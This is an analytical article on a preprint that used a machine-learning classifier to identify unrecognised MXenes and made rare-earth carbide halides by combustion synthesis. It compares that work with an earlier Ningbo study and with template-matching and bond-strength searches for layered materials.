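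The university's announcement quotes only Rosén and Saffar Shamshirgar, with no outside expert on whether the compounds are MXenes. The closest thing to an independent opinion is what other chemists have called them. Nine of the compounds pass both the core and gap tests, and other groups had already called at least five of them MXenes. The remaining four, Gd₂CBr₂, Y₂CBr₂, Sc₂NCl₂ and Zr₂NCl₂, are the clearest cases of compounds that are MXenes by a fairly strict standard and may have gone unrecognized until this search.

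The preprint's total of 49 additions to the MXene family, 38 from the databases and 11 new compounds from the laboratory, depends on the same choice. If the core had to contain carbon or nitrogen, the 11 new compounds would still count because they are all carbides, but the total would fall to 22.

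## Making the compounds in the laboratory

After the search, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues made 17 compounds, all rare-earth carbides with fluorine, chlorine or bromine on the surface. One was a known MXene and five came from the list of unrecognized compounds. The team presented the other 11 as new, but a Chinese group had already reported two of them in 2024. The figures for the team's laboratory work come from the August preprint.

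### Choosing what to make

The researchers summarized the scores by element rather than simply working down the list from the highest score. They looked for the metals, core elements and surface elements that were most consistently associated with a high model probability. The best combination was a rare-earth metal with a carbon core and a halogen surface.

The scores of individual compounds do not explain this choice. In the preprint's table, the two rare-earth carbides with bromine surfaces both score 0.974, but the three with fluorine surfaces score 0.848 to 0.874. The team made none of the rare-earth oxysulfides, which average 0.953. Chemical judgement probably also played a part, since most MXene chemists work with carbides.

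The team first tried its method on three yttrium compounds. It then combined each of seven lanthanides (praseodymium, neodymium, samarium, gadolinium, terbium, holmium and thulium) with fluorine and with bromine, which gives 14 compounds. Three of these were already on the list of forgotten compounds, leaving 11.

| Status in the preprint | Number | Compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Known MXene | 1 | Y₂CF₂ |
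| Previously unrecognized | 5 | Y₂CCl₂, Y₂CBr₂, Gd₂CF₂, Gd₂CBr₂, Ho₂CF₂ |
| New | 11 | Pr₂CF₂, Pr₂CBr₂, Nd₂CF₂, Nd₂CBr₂, Sm₂CF₂, Sm₂CBr₂, Tb₂CF₂, Tb₂CBr₂, Ho₂CBr₂, Tm₂CF₂, Tm₂CBr₂ |

The preprint's abstract includes gadolinium among the metals in the 11 new compounds. But both gadolinium compounds the team made are on its own list of older compounds, so the 11 new ones contain only six metals.

### How yttrium and PTFE become Y₂CF₂

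The team used self-propagating high-temperature synthesis (SHS), in which a powder mixture burns through on its own once lit, much like a sparkler. For Y₂CF₂ the ingredients are yttrium metal and PTFE, the plastic used in non-stick pans. PTFE is a long chain of C₂F₄ units, so it contains one carbon atom for every two fluorine atoms, exactly the proportion in Y₂CF₂:

4 Y + C₂F₄ → 2 Y₂CF₂

By weight, the mixture is about 78 per cent yttrium and 22 per cent PTFE. The synthesis has five steps:

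1. An electric current heats a tungsten coil for about 5 seconds, which ignites one spot in the mixture.
2. At 300 to 400 °C, the PTFE chains near that spot break up into C₂F₄ gas.
3. At about 660 °C, the gas breaks down further into reactive fragments with one carbon atom and one to three fluorine atoms.
4. The fragments react with yttrium and release heat, which sets off the same steps in the neighbouring material. The reaction continues until the ingredients run out.
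5. The sample cools to room temperature as a solid green pellet, about 5 minutes after the start.

The main competing product is yttrium fluoride, YF₃. Yttrium readily gives up three electrons, and three fluorine atoms can take them. In the first recipe, only about 60 per cent of the product was Y₂CF₂. Adding more carbon than the equation requires raised this to about 90 per cent. According to Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues, the extra carbon favours the formation of Y₂C, which has the composition of the MXene's core, leaving less yttrium to form YF₃.

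Linköping University describes the method as "completely new" and as working without external heating in "just a few seconds". The preprint, however, gives about 5 seconds for ignition alone and about 5 minutes for the whole process including cooling, and it rules out only sustained external heating. The burning may well take seconds, since most of the 5 minutes could be cooling, but the main text gives no separate time for it.

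Applying SHS to MXenes is new. Chemists have long used the method for other materials, and much of the same team had used it for a MAX phase containing molybdenum and yttrium. *Rapid and scalable combustion synthesis of (Mo2/3Y1/3)2AlC i-MAX* (2026) reports that this reaction finished in one minute. Other researchers had already made MXenes without etching. Druffel and colleagues made Y₂CF₂ directly in 2019 by heating the ingredients without air or water, and the University of Chicago describes direct syntheses from organohalides, molecules that contain both carbon and a halogen. The Linköping team also used organohalides to make its bromides and chloride.

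### Bromine and chlorine versions

To make Y₂CBr₂, the team replaced PTFE with carbon tetrabromide (CBr₄), which melts at 94 °C and breaks down at about 190 °C. The reaction is violent. A pressed pellet lost bromine as gas, and the product was only about 45 per cent Y₂CBr₂. The team then used loose powder in a graphite-lined crucible with a lid, which slowed the reaction and raised the Y₂CBr₂ content above 85 per cent. To make Y₂CCl₂, the team used hexachloroethane (C₂Cl₆), which turns to vapour at about 187 °C.

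| Product | Source of halogen | Reaction | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₂CF₂ | PTFE | 4 Y + C₂F₄ → 2 Y₂CF₂ | About 60%, then about 90% with extra carbon |
| Y₂CBr₂ | Carbon tetrabromide | 4 Y + CBr₄ + C → 2 Y₂CBr₂ | About 45% as a pellet, more than 85% as loose powder |
| Y₂CCl₂ | Hexachloroethane | 6 Y + C₂Cl₆ + C → 3 Y₂CCl₂ | "High", with no figure in the main text |

None of the three recipes uses hydrofluoric acid, a serious hazard in ordinary MXene production, or needs large amounts of water for washing. But they have their own hazards, since hexachloroethane releases chlorine gas as it breaks down and the bromide recipe can release bromine.

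Rosén told the university that larger-scale production will bring MXenes into wider use. SHS has an advantage here because a bigger batch doesn't need a bigger furnace. But a bigger batch holds its heat longer and traps more gas. Changing from a pellet to loose powder roughly doubled the purity of Y₂CBr₂, so a recipe that works for a small sample may need considerable adjustment for a kilogram.

### A reaction hotter than its calculated limit

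The reaction between yttrium and PTFE reached 1,740 K, although the team had calculated an adiabatic temperature of 1,627 K, which is what the products would reach if they kept all the heat of the reaction. A real pellet loses some heat to its surroundings, so it should stay below this limit. The bromide stayed below its limit, reaching 2,362 K compared with a calculated 2,519 K.

The calculated figure for the fluoride is probably too low. A rough check is possible with standard heats of formation, about −1,719 kilojoules per mole for YF₃ and −820 for each C₂F₄ unit of PTFE. Suppose that all the fluorine ended up as YF₃, with the remaining yttrium and carbon left over. Each C₂F₄ unit would then release

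4/3 × 1,719 − 820 ≈ 1,470 kJ

The products contain ten moles of atoms, which take roughly 0.3 kJ to warm by one degree, so 1,470 kJ would heat them well above 2,000 K, even allowing for melting. If Y₂CF₂ is the more stable product, forming it should release at least as much heat. By this estimate, the measured 1,740 K is below the true limit, as expected.

Uneven mixing could also have contributed, because a spot with too much PTFE would briefly burn hotter than average. Measurement error could have contributed too, since a burning pellet's temperature is difficult to measure. The discrepancy matters to anyone using such calculations to design a larger reactor, but it doesn't affect the identification of the product, which the team established by other means.

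### Evidence that the products are the intended compounds

X-ray diffraction is the main evidence. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, and a powder containing several compounds gives the sum of their patterns. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the expected pattern from the proposed structures, then adjusts the cell sizes and the proportions of the compounds until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. The purity figures come from this procedure and normally cover only crystalline material, so leftover carbon without a regular structure would not count as an impurity.

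Electron microscopy gives a more direct view. Side-on images of Y₂CF₂, Y₂CBr₂, Tm₂CF₂, Pr₂CBr₂ and Ho₂CBr₂ show regularly stacked layers that match the expected structure. Heavier atoms look brighter, so bromine is clearly visible on both faces of the sheets, while fluorine is much harder to see.

The team also measured the chemical composition and found about one halogen atom for each metal atom. This is right for M₂CT₂, but a compound such as YBr, which has the same layers without carbon in the middle, would give the same ratio. The better evidence for carbon is that several other properties agree with calculations for the carbon-containing crystal:

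| | Y₂CF₂, measured | Y₂CF₂, calculated | Tm₂CF₂, measured | Tm₂CF₂, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell height, c (Å) | 6.29 | 6.35 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| Band gap (eV) | 2.09 | 1.96 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Purity | About 90% | | About 54% | |

The band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely through the crystal. Metals have none, while silicon, the standard semiconductor, has a gap of 1.12 electronvolts (eV). Most earlier MXenes conduct like metals, so a gap of about 2 eV is unusual for the family.

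Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues compare their band gap for Y₂CF₂ with an earlier value of 1.9 eV, the direct gap reported by Druffel and colleagues. Druffel's team also found an indirect gap of 1.6 eV, which electrons can cross with the help of vibrations in the crystal. The Linköping team attributes the difference between its result and 1.9 eV to impurities, defects or the way it read the gap from the data. Researchers usually read the gap by plotting how strongly a powder absorbs light at each energy and extending the straight part of the curve down to zero. The answer can shift by a tenth of an electronvolt or more depending on where they place the line and whether they assume a direct or an indirect gap.

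Raman spectroscopy, which uses laser light to measure how a crystal vibrates, matched the calculations similarly well. The strongest vibration of Y₂CF₂ appeared at 254 cm⁻¹, compared with a calculated 245 cm⁻¹. The team attributes the difference to the real crystal's slightly smaller unit cell, which stiffens the bonds between yttrium and fluorine.

The evidence that Y₂CF₂, Y₂CBr₂ and Tm₂CF₂ formed is convincing, but the Tm₂CF₂ sample was impure. Nearly half of its crystalline material was other compounds, mainly thulium fluoride (TmF₃) and a thulium carbide (Tm₂C₃), so any measurement of the powder's conductivity or magnetism would be of a mixture. Adding carbon, which worked for yttrium, may not be enough here, because Tm₂C₃ already contains three times as much carbon per metal atom as the MXene. The main text gives purities for only these three of the 17 compounds, and the rest are in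 the supplement.

### Exposure to air and separation into sheets

The new compounds are sensitive to air. The team stored its powders under argon and photographed them as they sat in air for up to a month. Tm₂CF₂ changed from green to light red and appeared to swell, which Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues interpret as a reaction with oxygen or moisture. X-ray diffraction still detected the MXene after a month, but the main text does not give the fraction that survived.

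A compound that decomposes in damp air is a poor candidate for water purification, which Linköping University lists among the applications of MXenes in general. Sealed electronic components would be a more realistic use.

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues also do not report in the main text that they separated any of the 17 multilayer MXenes into sheets, a step called delamination. The bromides look more promising for delamination than the fluorides because the gaps between their layers are wider. The team suggests that the extra space would let other molecules enter and push the layers apart. It is debatable whether the fluorides, which make up eight of the 17 compounds and five of the 11 new ones, are stacks of separate sheets at all.

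Separating the crystals into single sheets, if it works, could also change their electronic properties. Fang and colleagues, the Chinese group that made similar compounds, calculated that Gd₂CCl₂ has an indirect band gap as a stacked crystal but a direct one as a single sheet. Materials with direct band gaps emit light much more efficiently.

### Calculated stability and magnetism

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues also used DFT to study 45 compositions, each combining yttrium or a lanthanide with fluorine, chlorine or bromine. They predicted that 43 would be stable. The exceptions were La₂CCl₂ and La₂CBr₂, whose calculated vibrations showed that the atoms would move away from their positions.

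The team defined "stable" fairly loosely, accepting compounds whose energy was up to 0.2 eV per atom higher than that of the lowest-energy competing mixture of other compounds. Four of the bromides it made have higher energies than their competing mixtures: Ho₂CBr₂ by 0.07 eV per atom, Gd₂CBr₂ by 0.08, Tb₂CBr₂ by 0.09 and Pr₂CBr₂ by 0.12. Such compounds can survive because their atoms cannot easily rearrange at room temperature, as with diamond, which is less stable than graphite. The team's success in making all four justifies some tolerance, but 43 of the 45 candidates pass the test, so it does little to show which ones chemists should try first.

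The team did not make 26 of the stable compositions, which the preprint describes as hypothetical and as candidates for future work. At least nine of them already exist. Fang and colleagues made six of the chlorides (with gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium and lutetium) and three of the bromides (with dysprosium, erbium and lutetium). Two of the nine, Gd₂CCl₂ and Lu₂CCl₂, are also on the preprint's list of compounds that chemists made decades ago. Neither team reports making the other 17.

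Most of the 45 compounds come out as semiconductors with band gaps between 1 and 2 eV. The preprint is inconsistent about the exceptions. It names only Ce₂CCl₂ and Ce₂CBr₂ in one place, but elsewhere it describes the cerium and ytterbium compounds as half-metals, which conduct electrons of one spin direction and block the other.

The predicted magnetism depends mainly on the metal. Lanthanide atoms often have unpaired electrons in an inner shell, called 4f, which make each atom act as a tiny magnet. In a ferromagnet these atomic magnets point the same way and add up, while in an antiferromagnet they alternate in direction and cancel. The calculations predict that the cerium, neodymium, erbium and ytterbium compounds are ferromagnetic, and that the yttrium, lanthanum and lutetium compounds are non-magnetic. They predict that most of the others are antiferromagnetic. The main text cites only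 one measurement in support, a 1992 finding by other researchers that Ho₂CF₂ becomes antiferromagnetic below 3.7 K.

### The earlier work in Ningbo

A team led from Ningbo published lanthanide MXenes before the Linköping group did. Fang and colleagues posted a preprint in October 2024, and *Nature* published the study online on 22 July 2026, a few weeks before the Linköping preprint and three months before the *Science* paper. The project took five years, according to the Chinese newspaper report *自下而上精准“编辑”，打开二维材料家族新大门* (张, 2026), which lists the same six lanthanides as the 2024 preprint.

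The two teams' compounds overlap only partly:

| Metal | Surfaces made in Linköping | Surfaces made in Ningbo |
|---|---|---|
| Scandium | | Cl |
| Yttrium | F, Cl, Br | Cl |
| Praseodymium, neodymium, samarium | F, Br | |
| Gadolinium, terbium, holmium | F, Br | Cl, Br |
| Dysprosium, erbium, lutetium | | Cl, Br |
| Thulium | F, Br | |

Four compounds are in both columns: Y₂CCl₂, Gd₂CBr₂, Tb₂CBr₂ and Ho₂CBr₂. The Linköping preprint lists Tb₂CBr₂ and Ho₂CBr₂ as new, so its count of 11 new compounds should be nine. It also lists seven metals as new to the MXene family, but three of them, gadolinium, terbium and holmium, were in the Ningbo preprint. The remaining four are praseodymium, neodymium, samarium and thulium.

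The Chinese Academy of Sciences is also partly wrong to describe the Ningbo team's six lanthanide MXenes as previously unreported, because whichever gadolinium compound it meant was already known.

The Ningbo method is slower but gives more insight into how the compounds form. Fang and colleagues used X-rays to follow the synthesis of Er₂CCl₂ as the temperature rose. Between 230 and 670 °C, the layered compound ErCl formed. At higher temperatures, the signal from graphite disappeared and the spacing of the layers grew, as expected if carbon was moving in between the metal layers. The team also tested mixtures with two or three chlorine atoms per erbium atom, but the graphite did not react, because only the 1:1 compound, ErCl, has enough spare electrons to give to carbon.

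The two groups disagree about the lighter lanthanides. Fang and colleagues wrote that the elements from lanthanum to europium do not readily form these MXenes, because their large atoms tend to build three-dimensional crystals such as La₃CBr₃ instead. The Linköping team reports making six compounds with praseodymium, neodymium and samarium, the most original part of its synthesis work, and its microscope images of Pr₂CBr₂ show the expected layers. Fast cooling may explain the difference. An SHS sample cools within minutes, which could preserve a layered compound that would turn into something more stable during longer heating in a furnace. The relatively high calculated energy of Pr₂CBr₂ fits this explanation, but reheating a finished sample would be a better test.

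The teams also disagree about magnetism. Fang and colleagues measured ferromagnetism in the gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium and erbium compounds, with Curie temperatures (below which the magnetic order sets in) of 36 to 60 K. They also calculated that Gd₂CCl₂ is ferromagnetic, whereas the Linköping team calculated that the gadolinium compounds are antiferromagnetic whichever halogen is on the surface.

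One reason for caution about the Ningbo measurements is that the ordering temperatures of the five metals span a surprisingly narrow range, from 36 to 60 K. In a series of crystals with the same structure, they usually fall by a factor of about six from gadolinium to erbium. The measured temperatures are also about 10 to 16 times the 3.7 K found for Ho₂CF₂. One possible cause is a magnetic impurity common to all the samples. The calculations are also uncertain, because the energy difference between the two kinds of order is often tiny. Neutron scattering would settle the question, because it can show how the atomic magnets are arranged.

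The 2024 preprint of the Ningbo work gives band gaps of 0.32 to 1.22 eV, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences gives 1.26 to 1.71 eV for the *Nature* paper. The ranges don't overlap, even though the preprint's measured gap for Gd₂CCl₂ (0.39 eV) almost matched the calculated one (0.38 eV). Close agreement between one optical measurement and one calculation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the same caution applies to the Linköping values for Y₂CF₂ and Tm₂CF₂.

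### What the syntheses show about the classifier

The successful syntheses are weak evidence of how well the classifier works. The main text reports no attempt to make a low-scoring compound, so there is nothing to compare the successes with. It also doesn't mention any failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate even for the compounds the team favoured.

Six of the 17 compounds could not have tested the classifier, because chemists already knew how their atoms were arranged. The other 11 are closely related to known compounds. Terbium lies between gadolinium and holmium in the periodic table, and chemists had reported the fluorides of both by 1992, so Tb₂CF₂ was easy to predict. Fang and colleagues arrived at terbium and holmium without searching a database. They noticed that layered halides already have most of the structure of a MXene.

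Praseodymium, neodymium and samarium would make a better test of the classifier, since the Ningbo results suggested that syntheses with these metals would fail. But the preprint's table of scores covers only compounds that chemists had already made, so it includes none of the 11 new ones. Even a high score for Pr₂CBr₂ would show only that its database entry, which was probably calculated, has the right layers. The synthesis showed that the real compound has them too, which confirms the structure the database builder assumed more than it confirms the classifier's output.

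A proper test of the classifier would use some of the 271 candidates it did not pass. The team could choose a few that suit the same method, make them, and determine their structures. A compound that forms without M₂XT₂ sheets would support the classifier, and one that forms with them would count against it. A compound that doesn't form at all would be uninformative.

Even a small test of low-scoring compounds would help. Suppose the team made three and found no MXene sheets in any of them, after finding sheets in all 11 of the new compounds it favoured. If the scores were irrelevant, the chance that the three failures among these 14 compounds would be exactly the three with low scores is 1 in 364. The real evidence would be somewhat weaker, because the 11 successes are so similar to one another. The comparison would also be fair only if the low-scoring compounds, like the 11, were rare-earth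 carbides or something close to them. The reaction takes 5 minutes, so most of the work would be analysing the products.

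## Comparing the classifier with other ways of searching

A simpler search would probably have found most of the compounds on the preprint's list. Every multilayer MXene of the type M₂XT₂ has the same order of layers, so a program could compare each of the 541 candidates with a few templates, without any training. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues compared four trained models with one another, but the preprint's main text reports no comparison with an untrained method, so it is unclear whether the Random Forest found anything that template matching would have missed.

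### Matching crystals to a template

A template, or structure prototype, is a known crystal whose elements the program treats as interchangeable. With Y₂CF₂ as the template, the program checks whether a candidate has atoms in the same places, even if they are not yttrium, carbon and fluorine.

The loosest version compares only the space group and the kinds of position the atoms occupy. Y₂CF₂ has one core atom at the corner of the cell and two pairs of atoms on vertical lines through (1/3, 2/3). Gd₂CCl₂ matches even though its sheets are much further apart, because the heights of the pairs can vary. But CaAl₂Si₂ also matches, with calcium in the core position, so this version still needs a chemical filter.

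A stricter version also compares distances. The structure matcher in pymatgen, a widely used open-source library, rescales two cells to the same volume and by default lets their edges differ by up to about a fifth. The Linköping team made two compounds, Ho₂CF₂ and Ho₂CBr₂, that differ by more than this. When the Ho₂CBr₂ cell is rescaled to the volume of the Ho₂CF₂ cell, it is 32 per cent taller (8.32 Å compared with 6.32 Å), so a search with only a fluoride template would miss the bromide.

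Differences in stacking cause a similar problem. Lu₂CCl₂ has three sheets in each cell and the space group R-3m, so a P-3m1 template would miss it. Covering the three most common space groups, each with a narrow and a wide gap, would take about six templates, still far fewer than the 1,050 labelled structures in the training set.

Free software already does much of this work. *Robocrystallographer* (Ganose and Jain, 2019) presents a program that writes descriptions of crystals. The program includes "fuzzy" prototype matching, which tolerates some differences from the template. This matching can handle different stackings, since the Materials Project's *Materials Data on Gd2CCl2* and *Materials Data on Lu2CCl2* both have the label "MAX Phase-like". *Materials Data on Sc2CCl2* lacks the label, although scandium has the same kinds of neighbours as the other two metals. A difference between software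 versions could explain this. But the classifier also gave Sc₂CCl₂ the lowest score of any carbide on its list, 0.802, so a trained model can come close to missing it too.

### Testing whether a crystal is layered

A layer test checks whether a crystal consists of sheets, without comparing it to a template. In the usual geometric version, the program treats two atoms as bonded if they are closer than a threshold based on their sizes. It then starts at one atom and follows the bonds. The crystal consists of sheets if the bonds lead to copies of that atom in only two independent directions, and is a continuous solid if they lead to copies in three.

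A layer test's distance threshold hardly matters for a crystal with wide gaps, such as Y₂CCl₂. In Y₂CF₂, however, the two yttrium–fluorine distances differ by only 0.04 Å, and the threshold would have to fall between them to separate the sheets. A layer test would therefore probably reject this known MXene.

### Y₂SO₂ in both tests

The yttrium oxysulfide Y₂SO₂, which is on the preprint's list, passes the template test. It has the same space group as Y₂CF₂, and its atoms occupy the same kinds of position. The bond lengths in the Materials Project's *Materials Data on Y2SO2* put yttrium at about 0.28 of the cell height and the next sheet's oxygen at about 0.62. The corresponding heights in Y₂CF₂ are 0.21 and 0.60. So the yttrium atoms are less than half an ångström from their positions in the template, which is within pymatgen's default tolerance.

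The same compound fails the layer test. Its yttrium–oxygen bonds are only 0.03 Å longer across the supposed gap than within the sheet, so almost any threshold that includes the shorter bonds also includes the longer ones. The samarium version is even harder to divide into layers, because its two bond lengths are 2.34 and 2.36 Å in the Materials Project's *Materials Data on Sm2SO2*.

Another yttrium compound, YOCl, helps to show where the natural layers of an oxysulfide are. The Materials Project's *Materials Data on YClO* describes it as a stack of separate sheets. Each oxygen atom has three yttrium neighbours at 2.29 Å and one at 2.30 Å, almost the same distances as in Y₂SO₂, but in YOCl all four bonds lie inside one sheet, with chlorine on its outer faces. The bond that crosses the supposed gap in Y₂SO₂ is therefore the kind that holds a sheet together in the closely related YOCl.

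YOCl also shows why a layer test cannot find MXenes without help, since it is layered but has the wrong ratio and the wrong order of layers. The two tests accept different compounds:

| Compound | Template based on Y₂CF₂, comparing positions only | Geometric layer test |
|---|---|---|
| Gd₂CCl₂ | Accepts | Accepts |
| Lu₂CCl₂ | Misses, because of its stacking | Accepts |
| Y₂CF₂ | Accepts | Probably rejects |
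| Y₂SO₂ | Accepts | Rejects |
| YOCl | Rejects | Accepts |

Counting neighbours combines the strengths of both methods. In a MXene stack with a clear gap, each metal atom has three core and three surface neighbours, each core atom has six metal neighbours, and each surface atom has three. Gd₂CCl₂, Lu₂CCl₂ and Sc₂CCl₂ match these counts, whatever their stacking. Y₂SO₂ doesn't, because its yttrium has seven neighbours and its oxygen has four. A search can include the fluorides and oxysulfides by allowing surface atoms a fourth neighbour.

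### What training adds

The Random Forest's main advantage is that one model can cover several stackings and gap widths. Its score also helps rank distorted crystals that a strict template would reject. These advantages would matter more for a family of materials whose structure is harder to describe. Most of the 525 MXene training examples probably came from swapping elements in a few known structures. If so, the forest is largely an indirect way of matching those structures.

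The classifier also makes the definition harder to inspect and change. With a neighbour count, researchers can see why each candidate was rejected and can change the rule in a line of code. To exclude oxysulfides from the Linköping search, the team would have to relabel examples, retrain the model and check that the scores had changed as intended.

For another search of this kind, I would start with templates and neighbour counts and train a model only if those methods missed known members of the family. The team could easily compare the two approaches on the original data by running a template matcher on the 541 candidates and examining every crystal that the matcher and the forest classified differently.

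### Two searches based on bond strength

Two other groups published large searches in 2026 that tested how strongly atoms hold together instead of how far apart they are. Both groups were looking for crystals of any kind that might separate into sheets, rather than for MXenes specifically.

Bagheri, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Discovery of Low-Dimensional Materials from Universal Computational Strategy*, measured bonds by force constants. Their program moves one atom by 0.01 Å and calculates how much the force on each other atom changes. A large change means a stiff connection. The program finds each atom's stiffest connection and uses the weakest of these as its threshold, so that every atom keeps at least one bond. It then follows the remaining bonds, as in the geometric test. Repeating this at higher thresholds gives a score from 0 to 1.

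Calculating these forces with DFT for a whole database would take too much computing time, so the team used MatterSim, a machine-learning model that predicts energies and forces. They first compared it with DFT on 4,458 crystals, and the two methods gave the same type of structure for 90.2 per cent of them. Two versions of DFT gave the same type in 90.0 per cent of cases, so MatterSim added little error beyond what the choice of DFT method already causes.

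Bagheri and colleagues began with 153,234 entries in the Materials Project. They removed very large cells, unstable compounds and crystals that a geometric test had already identified as layered or otherwise low-dimensional, which left 35,689. Of these, 24,515 passed a test for whether small vibrations would make the structure collapse. The force-constant method found 9,139 crystals with weakly connected parts, including 3,057 made of sheets. In 887 of these, the sheets looked separable and were absent from existing databases of two-dimensional materials.

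The second search came from the Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf and TU Dresden. Barnowsky, Timm and Friedrich (2025), in *High-Throughput Prediction of Exfoliable Non-van der Waals Materials from a Universal Potential*, estimated the energy of each bond from the two elements and the distance r between them:

V(r) = D(1 − e^(α(r₀ − r)))² + Ce^(−γr)/r

The first term describes covalent and metallic bonding, and the second describes ionic bonding. The team fitted the five constants (D, α, r₀, C and γ) separately for each of 1,540 pairs of elements, using DFT results for crystals from ICSD.

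One of the team's two algorithms deletes bonds, weakest first, until sheets remain. This can find uneven surfaces, but it fails for silicon, where all the bonds are equally strong. The other algorithm tries flat cuts in many directions and adds up the energy of the bonds each one breaks. For silicon, it correctly finds the plane along which the crystal splits.

A useful sheet must also survive the separation. The team therefore calculated a ratio:

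R = energy needed to break up the sheet / energy needed to separate it from the crystal

The method produced 44,030 possible surfaces or sheets from 24,566 crystals without conventional layers. The team kept the 2,531 distinct sheets that had the same composition as their parent crystal and a ratio above 1.5, then ran DFT calculations on all of them. About 64 per cent were stable against small vibrations, and 86 per cent needed less energy to separate than hematene, an iron oxide sheet that other researchers have already made.

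| | Bagheri and colleagues | Barnowsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals analysed | 35,689 | 24,566 |
| Measure of bonding | Force when an atom moves | Energy estimated from elements and distance |
| Ordinary layered crystals | Removed first | Removed first |
| Final candidates | 887 | 2,531 |

The Dresden method correctly identified 23 of 29 sheets that experimenters had made from crystals without conventional layers. Many of those 29 had ratios close to 1, however. The ratio is 1.06 for hematene and 1.13 for silicene, a sheet of silicon, so the cut-off of 1.5 would have excluded both. The result is encouraging, but it supports the general method more than the list of 2,531. The Finnish and Swedish group's list also needs checking. When the group compared the predicted vibrations of four of its sheets with DFT calculations, the agreement was not strong.

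Neither search could have replaced the one in Linköping. Both removed ordinary layered crystals at the start, and so discarded compounds such as Gd₂CCl₂, which are the clearest MXenes on the preprint's list. Bagheri and colleagues also left out lanthanum, lutetium and ytterbium, which occur in six of the 38 compounds.

The more tightly bound compounds might still form sheets, because bonds across the gap don't rule out separation. Bagheri and colleagues call a material easily exfoliable if separating its layers takes up to 0.56 joules per square metre, and potentially exfoliable if it takes less than 2.0 (converted from their units). Druffel and colleagues calculated 0.14 for Y₂CCl₂, which makes it easily exfoliable, and 0.90 for Y₂CF₂, which makes it potentially exfoliable. Hematene, a sheet material that has been exfoliated from hematite, takes about 2.2.

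For oxysulfides, the more serious problem is where the crystal would split. By the rule of thumb in the section on definitions, each yttrium–sulfur bond is weaker than each yttrium–oxygen bond, so deleting the weakest bonds first would leave yttrium–oxygen slabs and loose sulfur atoms instead of O–Y–S–Y–O sheets. Bagheri and colleagues found a similar division in Eu₂O₂CN₂, with europium–oxygen layers and separate CN₂ units between them. The Dresden team offers its method as a free web tool, according to *From crystal to new 2D materials space* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw. Running the 38 compounds through it would be a quick first check.

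### Predicting compounds nobody has made

A search for forgotten compounds starts with evidence that someone has made them, and often with a recipe, but it is limited to what chemists have tried. Prediction can cover every combination of elements, though someone then has to work out which ones can exist.

*High-Fidelity In Silico Dataset of Ordered Binary and Ternary MXenes*, from November 2026, shows how difficult that is. Its 1,040 structures come from removing the aluminium from three MAX phases and substituting 13 metals. According to DFT calculations, all of them have a higher energy than competing compounds under ordinary conditions. Temperatures between 500 and 2,000 K would stabilize 115 of them, and a pressure of 10 gigapascals, about 100,000 atmospheres, would stabilize 23. Twenty are in both groups. Changing the supply of carbon would stabilize another three, for a total of 121.

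These results are for bare sheets, so they don't contradict the Linköping team's predictions for stacked, halogen-covered compounds. Calculations on bare sheets would have been a poor guide to which of the old compounds exist. For example, the bare Sc₂C sheet is 0.40 eV per atom higher in energy than competing phases, yet chemists made the chlorine-covered stack, Sc₂CCl₂, in 1986.

The same paper counts only four multilayer MXenes in the Materials Project: Ti₃C₂, Ti₃N₂, V₂C and Cr₃N₂. None has atoms attached to its surfaces. The database also contains Gd₂CCl₂, Lu₂CCl₂ and Sc₂CCl₂, but their descriptions don't use the word "MXene". A search by structure, whether it uses a classifier or a template, is most useful for finding such entries.

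*A Panoramic View of MXenes via an Atomic Coordination-Based Design Strategy* (2026) uses known solids to predict new MXenes. It tests whether the arrangements of neighbours around metal and nonmetal atoms in bulk crystals persist in MXenes. In its DFT calculations, which use arrangements from four types of bulk parent, the stability of a MXene closely follows that of its parent. If this holds widely, old crystal records could help predict new MXenes as well as reveal forgotten ones.

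By 2019, researchers had already used machine learning to predict which MXenes chemists could make. Their method, positive-and-unlabelled learning, trains on known successes without treating everything else as a failure.

### Whether the approach carries over to other families

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues write that their approach "can be generalized to other materials families". That is plausible, but they have not shown it. Neither the preprint's main text nor Linköping University's announcement describes a search for another family. They widened the definition of a MXene by allowing sulfur and phosphorus in the core, but the classifier still had to recognize the same layers.

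The programs that download structure files and convert them to descriptors should need little change. Most of the other work would have to start again:

| Family | New labels | New filter | New checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thicker MXenes | Stacks with two or more core layers | Ratios such as 3:2:2 | Whether the surfaces are complete and the sheets separable |
| MAX phases | Known MAX phases and similar layered crystals | Ratios such as 2:1:1 and 3:1:2 | Whether etching can remove the A layer |
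| Perovskites | Ideal and distorted examples | 1:1:3 and multiples of it | Which distortions still count |
| Altermagnets | Crystals with known magnetic order | Magnetic elements, with no fixed ratio | Measurements of the magnetic order |

Altermagnets, which physicists named in 2022, are magnets whose atomic magnets cancel out but which still affect electrons of opposite spin differently. As with MXenes, some of the compounds are much older than the name. But an ordinary structure file doesn't record which way the atomic magnets point, so the Linköping descriptors would lack the information that defines the family. Structure files do describe perovskites well, but chemists have known that family for so long that there are probably few unrecognized members left.

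The method is therefore most promising for families that were named recently, have old members and are defined by atomic positions. A template would also work for many of these families. The literature search would need as much care as before.

Unlike the classifier, the bond-strength searches cover many kinds of crystal without new labels for each. However, they only predict where a crystal might separate and cannot assign it to a named family. The Dresden team found that its method identifies the right layers in a few MAX phases, but left a detailed study for later.

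A convincing test of the Linköping approach would use a family of compounds whose members are already well known. The team could hide every member first reported before 1990, train the classifier on the rest, and count how many hidden compounds it recovered. Running a template matcher on the same data would show whether the classifier performed better by enough to justify the effort of training it.
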